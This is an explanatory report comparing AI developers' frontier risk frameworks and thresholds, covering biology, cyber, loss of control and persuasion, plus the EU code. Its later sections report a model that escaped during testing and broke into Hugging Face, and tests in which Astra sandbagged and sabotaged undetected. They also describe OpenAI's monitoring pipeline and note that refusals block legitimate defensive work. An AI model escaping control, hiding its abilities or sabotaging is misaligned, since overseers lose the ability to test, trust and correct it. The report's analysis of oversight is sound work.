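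A slow harm can meet the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion if it has no workable remedy, so the objection that the criterion excludes all slow harms is not quite right. But it does exclude slow harms that people could repair, even if no one does. Discrimination in hiring might continue for decades and still fail the test, because an employer could in principle stop it tomorrow. The objection to this criterion seems to me the more serious of the two, because better measurement would not help.

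### How many deaths count as severe?

OpenAI's severity threshold is far higher than the legal ones. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a frontier model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The amended Act closely follows California's text and appears to use the same threshold of more than 50 people.

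OpenAI's threshold for casualties is about 40 times California's if "thousands" means at least 2,000, and its threshold for economic damage is 200 times as high if "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, although California counts only property damage. Meta describes its cyber outcomes as "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss" and doesn't give figures for either.

The gap between the two thresholds is less alarming than it looks because they serve different purposes. OpenAI uses its definition to choose which categories to track, while California uses its own to define the risks that a developer must address in its published framework. A chemical attack that killed 200 people would fall well short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI would still have safeguards against it, because chemical weapons belong to a tracked category whose worst case is much larger.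 The difference would matter for a kind of harm that could plausibly kill a few hundred people at once but never thousands.

A lower threshold would not bring in hate speech or the hypothetical medical deaths either. California's law counts only harm from a single incident, so 300 separate deaths do not qualify. It also covers only certain events: expert-level help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and some serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from control. The law therefore covers similar kinds of harm to the developers' lists, though its thresholds are much lower.

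### Scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI examined how well twelve companies explain such choices. They turned risk management practices from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance into 65 weighted criteria. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the process. The researchers scored each company on every criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%, giving a firm promise more credit than a phrase such as "may consider". Two further researchers reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

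Stelling and colleagues gave low scores to every developer they assessed. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. OpenAI scored highest on identifying risks, the part of the assessment most relevant here.

| Framework | Score for identifying risks |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% |
| Anthropic | 26% |
| Meta | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% |
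| Median of all twelve | 16% |
| Best practice on each criterion, combined | 47% |

Nine of the twelve companies monitor between two and four areas of risk, and most do not explain why they left others out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% for justifying exclusions. The researchers credit OpenAI and Meta with publishing criteria, but object that neither company explains which criteria the excluded risks fail. Readers therefore have to work out for themselves most of the entries in the nuclear and persuasion rows of the table above. Cohere does give a reason for leaving out nuclear weapons and self-replication. It considers studies of them methodologically immature, which, like OpenAI's decision on nuclear weapons, is a judgement about the evidence rather than the severity of the harm.

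No company published probability or severity scores for ranking its risks, so outsiders cannot check whether any of the lists is based on expected harm, or even whether the developer tried to estimate it. All twelve companies also scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives a number of victims but no acceptable probability.

These scores need some caution because the researchers graded the companies' documents rather than their practices, so a company with careful internal methods and a vague document would score badly. They assessed Anthropic's version 2.2, which Anthropic has since rewritten. They based the criteria on an earlier proposal for AI risk management and present them as an ideal that no company yet meets. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall. Other assessments produce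 different rankings. Meta scores 21% overall here and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch, which also rates developers' wider safety practices, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

A larger limitation for ranking harms is the list of risks the researchers expected to find. They suggest four areas: CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, including automated AI research. They particularly praise Google DeepMind for covering all four. They did not mark companies down for omitting hate speech or bias, so the study cannot show whether those harms deserve a threshold.

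The lowest marks were for finding risks that nobody has yet identified, where every company scored between 0% and 10%. Amazon and G42 hinted that open-ended attempts to make a model misbehave might reveal new dangers, and NVIDIA mentioned testing for "emerging risks", but none of the three committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk. OpenAI's criteria would not help find such risks, because the plausibility test requires an already identified path to harm.

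Meta's score seems a little harsh. Its 2025 framework already provided for workshops where experts would look for new catastrophic outcomes, and for new tests if they found any. The score may be low because the researchers were looking mainly for open-ended testing of models. Meta also did not commit to a schedule. In the framework's second version, Meta promises to look for further risks in research, user feedback, serious incidents and near misses. Any new risk must still meet the same four criteria before Meta sets a threshold for it.

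## Which harms do the main developers put first today?

Biological weapons and cyberattacks lead almost every list. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, eleven cover biological weapons in some form and ten cover cyberattacks. Cohere's framework, the only one that omits biological weapons, names malware, and counting malware as a cyberattack would raise the second figure to eleven. The third most common category, AI that speeds up AI research, appears in only six frameworks. Five cover some form of loss of control, two cover manipulation, two cover discrimination, and one covers the sexual exploitation of children.

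OpenAI gives biology and cybersecurity the same two levels, High and Critical, but so far only cybersecurity has reached Critical. In 2026, cyber risk led the company to delay training and to keep its strongest hacking tools from most customers.

### Six developers' lists

The table below compares six large developers. The rows for Google and Meta include their 2026 revisions, and those for Microsoft and xAI follow METR's comparison. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since then, so its row shows its 2025 commitments, not its current rules.

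| Developer | Threshold categories | Levels | What crossing a level requires | Only watched or tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High, Critical | High: security controls, plus safeguards against misuse for biology and cyber. Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Nuclear and radiological weapons; long-range autonomy; self-replication; sandbagging; undermining safeguards |
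| Google DeepMind | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment | Critical Capability Levels; lower Tracked Capability Levels for CBRN and misalignment | Critical: security for the model and safeguards on its use. Tracked: possible review | No separate list |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | CBRN; AI research | CBRN-3, CBRN-4; further thresholds for AI research | Stronger security and safeguards on use | Cyber operations |
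| Meta | Cyber; chemistry and biology; loss of control | High, Critical | High: release only with tested safeguards. Critical (2025 version): stop development if Meta cannot reduce the risk | Gradual or partly repairable harms, left to other processes |
| Microsoft | CBRN; offensive cyber; advanced autonomy, including AI research | Low, medium, high, critical | Safeguards that depend on the level; conditions for halting release and development | No separate list |
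| xAI | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | Numerical thresholds on tests | Safeguards on use and security for the model; conditions for halting release, but not development | No separate list |

The developers' commitments differ in firmness as well as subject. xAI's numerical thresholds should be easier for outsiders to check than Microsoft's risk levels, which are described in words, but xAI writes only that it "may utilize" its thresholds. Microsoft argues that its approach is more flexible while the science of testing is still new.

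### Where to draw the line on biology

Developers agree that biological weapons are among the harms to put first, but they set different thresholds. These differ mainly in how skilled the user is and whether the weapon is already known.

OpenAI's High level covers models that give a novice meaningful help towards a known threat. A model reached Anthropic's similar CBRN-3 level by significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it. CBRN-4 concerned states with their own expert teams. A model could reach it by designing new weapons, greatly speeding up existing work or sharply lowering the technical barriers.

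Microsoft has four steps:

- Low: the model gives no answer, or only public information.
- Medium: it gives an expert some help with a known threat.
- High: it gives an expert meaningful help with a new threat, or a person of medium skill meaningful help with a known one.
- Critical: it gives an expert meaningful help with a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one much easier for a person of low skill.

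Microsoft would rate a model Critical if it could guide someone with hardly any scientific training through the production of a known pathogen. OpenAI would rate the same model High, because its Critical level requires either a dangerous new threat or a model that completes the whole engineering cycle without a human. The companies use the same labels for different abilities, so nobody can compare their models by label alone.

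Meta's 2025 framework listed scenarios in which small groups of low or moderate skill acquire known weapons of medium impact. High-impact agents appeared only in scenarios with highly skilled groups. The Emirati company G42 worries about a person with only introductory biology experience. It also plans to develop measures for biological design tools, which are specialised programs that outsiders have studied less than chatbots.

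Google comes closest to ranking by expected harm. A model reaches Google's first CBRN level if it helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add "expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. In principle, this accounts for likelihood, which OpenAI's criteria leave out. But as Stelling and colleagues found, no developer publishes the probabilities, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

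Developers combine several kinds of evidence to decide whether a model has crossed such a line. METR reports that Anthropic ran trials of how much novices benefited from access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tested whether the model could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and gave it a public set of questions about laboratory biology.

OpenAI's biology risk ratings rose gradually. Under its first framework, it rated o1-preview, an early reasoning model, "medium" because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. It later judged that its deep research tool, without safeguards, was close to being able to help novices meaningfully. By June 2025 OpenAI was preparing for models that would reach High, and it still rated GPT-6 Astra High in September 2026.

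### AI that speeds up AI research

OpenAI rates a model High for AI self-improvement if it helps the company's own researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with their position in 2024.

The Critical level is fully automated AI research. OpenAI's early sign of it is an agent that does research better than human scientists. The late sign is a model that produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is going from o1 to o3, another reasoning model, in four weeks, which implies a normal pace of about 20 weeks.

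Neither sign is a very good warning. The late one is fairly concrete, but by the time it appears, AI research would already have been running at five times its old speed for months. The early one would give more notice, but people can argue for a long time over whether an agent is better than a human scientist. Either sign is enough, so OpenAI could act on the early one, but it would have to rely on a disputed judgement.

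In METR's count, agreement on this category also looks weaker than its place in the top three suggests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon name it, but G42 and NVIDIA do not, and neither did Meta in the version METR compared.

### Nuclear weapons and manipulation

Six of the twelve frameworks cover nuclear weapons, because those developers use the combined category of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. OpenAI does no more than monitor nuclear and radiological threats, and Meta, Magic and G42 leave them off their lists.

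This difference may be smaller than it looks, because a developer can list a harm without testing for it separately. Microsoft applies one set of definitions to all four kinds of weapon, so the word "nuclear" in the category's name does not prove that nuclear risk has its own test. Similarly, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical threats as one category and builds safeguards against both, but it uses its biological tests to decide when a model has reached High or Critical for the pair.

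On manipulation the disagreement is real. Google DeepMind and NVIDIA include it and OpenAI removed it, a decision the next section takes up.

### Loss of control

METR lists an unusually varied set of dangers related to AI autonomy and control. Google tests for misalignment, Magic for a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own, and Microsoft for advanced autonomy. Naver and xAI use the broader term "loss of control", which Meta adopted in the second version of its framework.

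OpenAI tracked "model autonomy" in its first framework and split it up in 2025. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, while long-range autonomy and self-replication became Research Categories, alongside sandbagging and undermining safeguards. Long-range autonomy is a model's ability to carry out a long plan, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it.

Some of these watched abilities matter only when a model is dangerous in another way. OpenAI plans to require a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model capable of long-range autonomy also reaches High or Critical in any Tracked Category. If a model at either level can undermine safeguards, OpenAI must show that its protections would still work. OpenAI seems to reason that a model able to work alone for days is far more worrying if it can also break into computers.

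OpenAI has since found evidence of two of the watched abilities in Astra. The model could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do more than what it tends to do. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, a model that can hide its abilities from tests is a problem for a developer that relies on those tests to decide when to act.

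### Child exploitation and discrimination

Cohere and NVIDIA have the most unusual lists. Cohere divides risks into malicious use, such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful outputs, such as insecure code or an answer that leads to illegal discrimination. NVIDIA lists unlawful discrimination at scale alongside cyberattacks, CBRN and manipulation. It decides which risks apply based on a model's capabilities, intended use and autonomy.

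METR explains the difference by noting that both companies emphasise the risks of particular fields of use, not only catastrophes. A bank that uses a model to screen loan applications is much more likely to discriminate unlawfully than to help someone build a weapon. Cohere's list makes good sense for such a customer if harms are ranked by likelihood.

OpenAI addresses child exploitation in its usage policy, so Cohere does not necessarily guard against it more strictly. Neither Cohere nor NVIDIA sets capability thresholds. Such thresholds suit a harm like discrimination poorly, because many models can produce a discriminatory answer and what usually matters is how often they do.

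### Cyber risk becomes "High"

OpenAI gave cyber risk more weight as its models got better at hacking. It has measured this ability with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). The second model specialises in coding, so the comparison may overstate the general trend, but OpenAI expected its next models to keep improving.

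As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, the first time it had done so for any model. A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the number of attacks people can carry out. It might do this by automating either a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice.

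OpenAI released the model despite the rating. To limit misuse, it trained models to refuse harmful requests, ran classifiers to detect misuse, and investigated suspicious activity afterwards. OpenAI says it has strengthened these safeguards with each launch since February. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity and blocked more of the jailbreaks that work across many requests.

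In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, only the cyber category triggers the planned safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's reason is that a model that can escape a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted programs, could defeat the company's means of tracking every other risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged these safeguards inadequate.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that this worry was justified and that the precautions had a gap. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated the model. The framework required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, but the break-in happened during a test. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it thought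 were the riskiest.

### The first "Critical" rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical. Although Astra had not taken part in the break-in, OpenAI the same day restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and began monitoring its reasoning whenever it acted as an agent.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from scored attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company also put its largest planned run on hold and restarted it on 28 August.

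In OpenAI's new monitoring system, detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity.

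OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

The evidence came from automated tests and from experts. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra gained control far more often than Sol while writing much less text. It also discovered and used two unreported flaws.

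In tests led by experts, Astra broke into a browser. It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control of the machine.

This is strong evidence of skill, but it does not quite match the wording of the threshold. A browser and an operating system are important targets but hardly "many" critical systems, and OpenAI did not specify which of its two conditions Astra had met. As an earlier section reported, the security firm Irregular found no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI seems to have chosen the cautious reading, which suggests that companies do not always interpret their own thresholds as leniently as possible.

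The restrictions were looser than the framework's wording might suggest. OpenAI had promised to halt development at a Critical rating until it had specified adequate safeguards. In practice, it paused the work that fell short of its new controls and continued smaller projects under stricter controls. This may satisfy the promise, since OpenAI was specifying the safeguards at the same time and had not yet confirmed the rating.

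Astra went on sale two days after the announcement, without its most advanced cyber abilities. A small group of testers got those first, and OpenAI planned to extend access to defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also trained it to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky. OpenAI acknowledged that these limits would block some legitimate defensive work (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

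### The same skill for different customers

A rating describes what a model can do, while access rules decide who can use that ability. OpenAI rated both GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised security model, and its ordinary Sol model High, though they differ widely in how often they respond to requests for advanced security work, such as building a chain of exploits or getting around a login. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of such requests. Sol responded to 1.5%, and the version for Daybreak Blue customers to 2%.

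Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, received a Critical rating in November. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, classed as high severity, CNA reported. It also helped them develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. OpenAI sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes.

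Most of these figures are OpenAI's own, although Mozilla's classification gives the Firefox result some outside support. They also describe people working with the model, so they do not show how much it could have done alone, as the first condition for Critical requires. They are still more persuasive evidence of practical danger than a benchmark score, because the flaws were in software that people use.

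OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its tier for authorised work such as testing a company's defences by attacking them. It planned to extend access to all approved Red customers over the following weeks. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) attributes the narrow release to fears that, in the wrong hands, the model could greatly increase cyberattacks. On the same day, OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer.

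By the end of 2026, cyber risk restricted OpenAI's models more than biological risk did, even though OpenAI's worst biological scenario involves millions of deaths and its worst cyber scenarios give no death toll. The restrictions depend on which capability thresholds models have reached, and models became skilled at hacking before they became skilled at designing new pathogens, so the tighter cyber restrictions don't mean that OpenAI considers hacking the worse harm.

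### Anthropic's different approach to cyber

Anthropic tested its models' cyber skills in 2025 but set no formal threshold for them. METR includes cyber operations among the threats that version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy covered. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had not committed in advance to particular safeguards at a particular level of hacking ability. It could still restrict a model after a worrying result, but outsiders had no written threshold to hold it to. METR's comparison predates Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, so it does not show whether the company has set a threshold since.

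The argument for Anthropic's approach is that cyber skills rise gradually and also help defenders, so any single threshold is somewhat arbitrary. OpenAI's experience partly supports this, since it had to interpret vague words such as "many" and "hardened" to rate Astra. But the threshold also had an effect, because once OpenAI suspected that Astra had crossed it, the company said so publicly and tightened its controls within a day.

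### OpenAI's unfinished replacement

OpenAI's cyber scale has no level above Critical, so a future model could be far better at hacking than Astra and get the same rating. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining, for each systemic risk, at least one level that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework by itself no longer includes such a level for cyber. OpenAI could supply one in the companion document it wrote for regulators in May 2026, although it described the Preparedness Framework there as the foundation of its approach.

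In August 2026 the company wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework, and promised to bring its new safeguards together across training and deployment. It does not appear to have published the new version by late November, so the April 2025 version seems to remain in force alongside many new practices.

OpenAI described those practices on 18 November. It now divides a model's life into research, use by its own employees, and public release, and a model must pass a safety review before each new stage. During research, OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolation so that staff can find weaknesses before a model in training does. As a model gains wider access, OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on evidence that the model behaves as intended. It has also introduced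 safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

These changes have moved misalignment up the order. In the April 2025 framework, a model's ability to undermine safeguards is only a Research Category, but Astra had to pass alignment tests before OpenAI's employees could use it widely. Misaligned behaviour can now stop a model at OpenAI, and by that measure it ranks alongside biology and cyber.

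OpenAI has also proposed thresholds based on a model's general ability rather than on a particular harm. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that the company wants leading developers to agree on shared ability levels and to prove that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first requirement would be that people can monitor the system's behaviour well enough. OpenAI suggests measuring ability with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests.

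Such a scheme would catch dangers that nobody had thought to list, and every framework that Stelling and colleagues examined is weak at this. It would be a poor guide to particular harms, however, because a model's skill at predicting text does not show whether it can repair a failed virology experiment or break into a browser. Developers would still need separate tests for biology and cyber.

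## Why did OpenAI stop tracking persuasion, and what does the law require?

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four tracked categories. A high enough persuasion score could block a release, as a high weapons score could. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. In May 2026 it included the risk again, under the name "harmful manipulation", in a document for regulators, but set no thresholds for it.

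### A scale from low to critical

In 2023 OpenAI described persuasion as the risk that a model's articles or conversations convince people to change their beliefs or act on them. It graded models by the kind of human persuasion they could match. Strong persuasion, such as a one-to-one conversation with a voter or a highly polished podcast, is normally rare because it takes a lot of work. A model could produce anything up to its own level with almost no effort.

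| Level | How well the model persuades | Why the level matters, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Very little, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | Like an op-ed in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Helps biased journalism, campaigns to turn out voters, and typical scams |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
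| Critical | Well enough to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI planned to score each model with and without safeguards. It would release a model only if its score with safeguards was Medium or lower in every category, and develop it further only if that score was High or lower. A High score for persuasion was therefore enough to stop a release, even if the model could not help anyone make a biological weapon. OpenAI could then add safeguards, such as limiting access to trusted users, until the score fell to Medium.

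Even when OpenAI tracked persuasion, its rule did not stop ordinary disinformation. OpenAI compared a model rated Medium for persuasion to "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce" for politics, marketing or trickery, and was prepared to release it. The category would have held back only exceptionally persuasive models, a much narrower concern than the fake news that worried the company in 2019.

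OpenAI admitted that its thresholds were speculative. It had chosen the four categories as the smallest set of "tripwires" that would cover any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. The persuasion category also included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access).

According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI published results under the framework for GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and several other systems. If OpenAI kept to its rule, none of them scored above Medium for persuasion once safeguards were in place. At least one outside reader thought the early models were well below that limit. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi recalls giving GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023, about 1.5 for persuasion on a scale from 1 (Low) to 4 (Critical), the lowest of his five scores for that model.

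### Three reasons for the removal

OpenAI gave three reasons for dropping persuasion in version 2 of the framework.

- Other rules already cover it. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbids the use of its products to manipulate political views. The company also restricts political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigates misuse such as covert influence operations.
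- Many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. OpenAI's examples were its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, a group that sets standards for recording where a piece of media came from, and its support for bills on the same subject in Florida and California.
- Persuasion does not fit the framework's criteria for severe harms.

OpenAI does not say which of its five criteria persuasion fails. Difficulty of measurement cannot be the whole explanation, because the risk from nuclear weapons is also hard to measure, and OpenAI made that a Research Category but not persuasion. OpenAI probably concluded that the harm from persuasion was not severe enough, or that people could repair it.

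thezvi favours the second explanation. He could find only one technical ground for the exclusion, the requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. The difference matters for what would change OpenAI's mind. If severity is the obstacle, the company should reconsider when models become able to do much more damage. If reversibility is the obstacle, it should reconsider when the effects turn out to last.

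OpenAI moved parts of the old persuasion category into two of its Research Categories. Deception now comes under "undermining safeguards", and social engineering under "long-range autonomy". OpenAI still watches for models that might deceive their developers or trick an employee during a cyberattack, but it stopped tracking persuasion of voters, customers and the rest of the public.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI would no longer assess models for persuasion risk before releasing them. OpenAI promised to keep studying how persuasive its models are and how they affect users' emotional well-being, so some testing may continue, but no result obliges the company to hold a model back. By the signs that best reveal a developer's priorities, persuasion fell from the top group to the harms that appear only in rules for users.

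### Was it a mistake?

The experts who spoke to Goldman and Kahn disagreed. A safety researcher at another organisation, who asked for anonymity, thought it reasonable to deal with disinformation through the terms of service. He argued that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a more ambiguous danger than help with a chemical attack. Persuasion can do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots could get people to question conspiracy theories. But hacking skill also has good uses, and OpenAI still tracks it, so ambiguity alone cannot justify leaving persuasion out.

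Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and two other institutions, objected that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion might be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or people living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, the founder of TrueMedia, which makes tools against manipulated media, called the change a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive. He also suspected a commercial motive, which a later section examines. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their models were getting closer to posing it.

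thezvi makes the most detailed case against the removal. He accepts that OpenAI and society can handle Medium persuasion by ordinary means, and that a developer has good reason to leave out a harm it can deal with after it starts. But he doubts that this describes a model at the old Critical level. People normally reverse a harm once they recognise it, and a sufficiently persuasive model could convince them that nothing was wrong. It might even convince its testers that it was not very persuasive. Since a preparedness framework exists to catch dangers early, he argues, OpenAI should measure persuasion well before models reach that point.

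### AI against debaters and canvassers

Much better evidence came from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI systems with increasingly skilled people in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The persuasive effect is how many points higher a group's agreement was at the end than the control group's.

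| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | Effect on attitudes | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations (median); a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues; about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
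| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the best could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The coaching showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. It may have helped a little, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group.

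The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The claims did not need to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted a group's persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their feeling that the other side had lied.

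A fourth experiment tested whether AI could change what people do as well as what they think. After talking to either an AI system or a canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

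The effects faded, however. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision participants made about four and a half months later.

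### What the experiments change

On OpenAI's old scale, a model reached Medium if it persuaded about as well as a typical person. The AI systems in these experiments did far better. It is unclear whether they would count as High, because nobody has measured a "country-wide change agent", and a champion debater does not fit that description. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI would have had to decide whether they did, and a High rating would have required more safeguards before release. Bogen's worry about timing therefore looks well founded, although ChatGPT-4o was among the systems tested, so part of the ability may have existed before OpenAI dropped the category.

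If OpenAI excluded persuasion because people can recover from it, the follow-up gives that decision better support, since about 85% of the effect was gone within ten months. But persuasion that wears off after an election can still have changed votes.

thezvi's worst case remains distant. A model at the Critical level could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, whereas about half of the opponents in these experiments held out against the AI. The participants were rating policies or giving away part of a £1 bonus, so little was at stake for them. On the other hand, his advice to measure early looks sensible. Hackenburg and colleagues note that early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average, and by 2026 AI was beating champions.

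How many people a campaign reaches may matter more than how persuasive its AI model is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 million people vote in an election, and a campaign gets 100,000 of them to talk with the model for 14 minutes. If one in ten switches sides, 10,000 votes move and the margin changes by 20,000, or 0.2 percentage points. That would decide only a very close race. With 2 million conversations, the same model would change the margin by 4 points.

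This is a good argument for monitoring use after release, as OpenAI prefers to do. Testing a model on its own can't show how many voters a campaign will reach, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that few people may sit through such long conversations outside a paid survey. Monitoring might catch a campaign that runs thousands of accounts.

A usage policy restrains a developer's customers but not the developer itself, which can decide which positions its models will argue for. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics.

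OpenAI's example of a societal remedy, records of where media came from, also looks weak against this kind of persuasion. Such records can help people spot a faked photograph. The closest equivalent in a text conversation is a label that identifies the writer as an AI, and earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues did not find that these labels make messages less persuasive. Shorter and slower replies would apparently do more, but they would also make a chatbot less useful for other things.

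On this evidence, persuasion would have made a good Research Category. The experiments show that researchers can measure how persuasive a model is before its release, and that models have passed expert human level in text. They do not show deaths in the thousands or link a 13-point shift in opinion to any particular disaster, and nobody yet knows what this ability does at scale. OpenAI created its Research Categories for questions of this kind, and putting persuasion there would not have blocked any model.

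### The EU's four systemic risks

European law treats manipulation differently. The EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) explains how they can do so. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* states that the code is voluntary. Companies that follow it can cite this as evidence of compliance, but not as conclusive proof.

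For a while, it was unclear whether the code would require companies to test for manipulation. In April 2025, the month OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were unhappy with the latest draft, which made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy optional instead of mandatory. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the final text of July 2025 requires companies to always assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

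The AI Office's text describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers. A model might do this by persuasion, deception or messages tailored to each person. The code treats long exchanges in which people are unaware of the influence as a particular concern.

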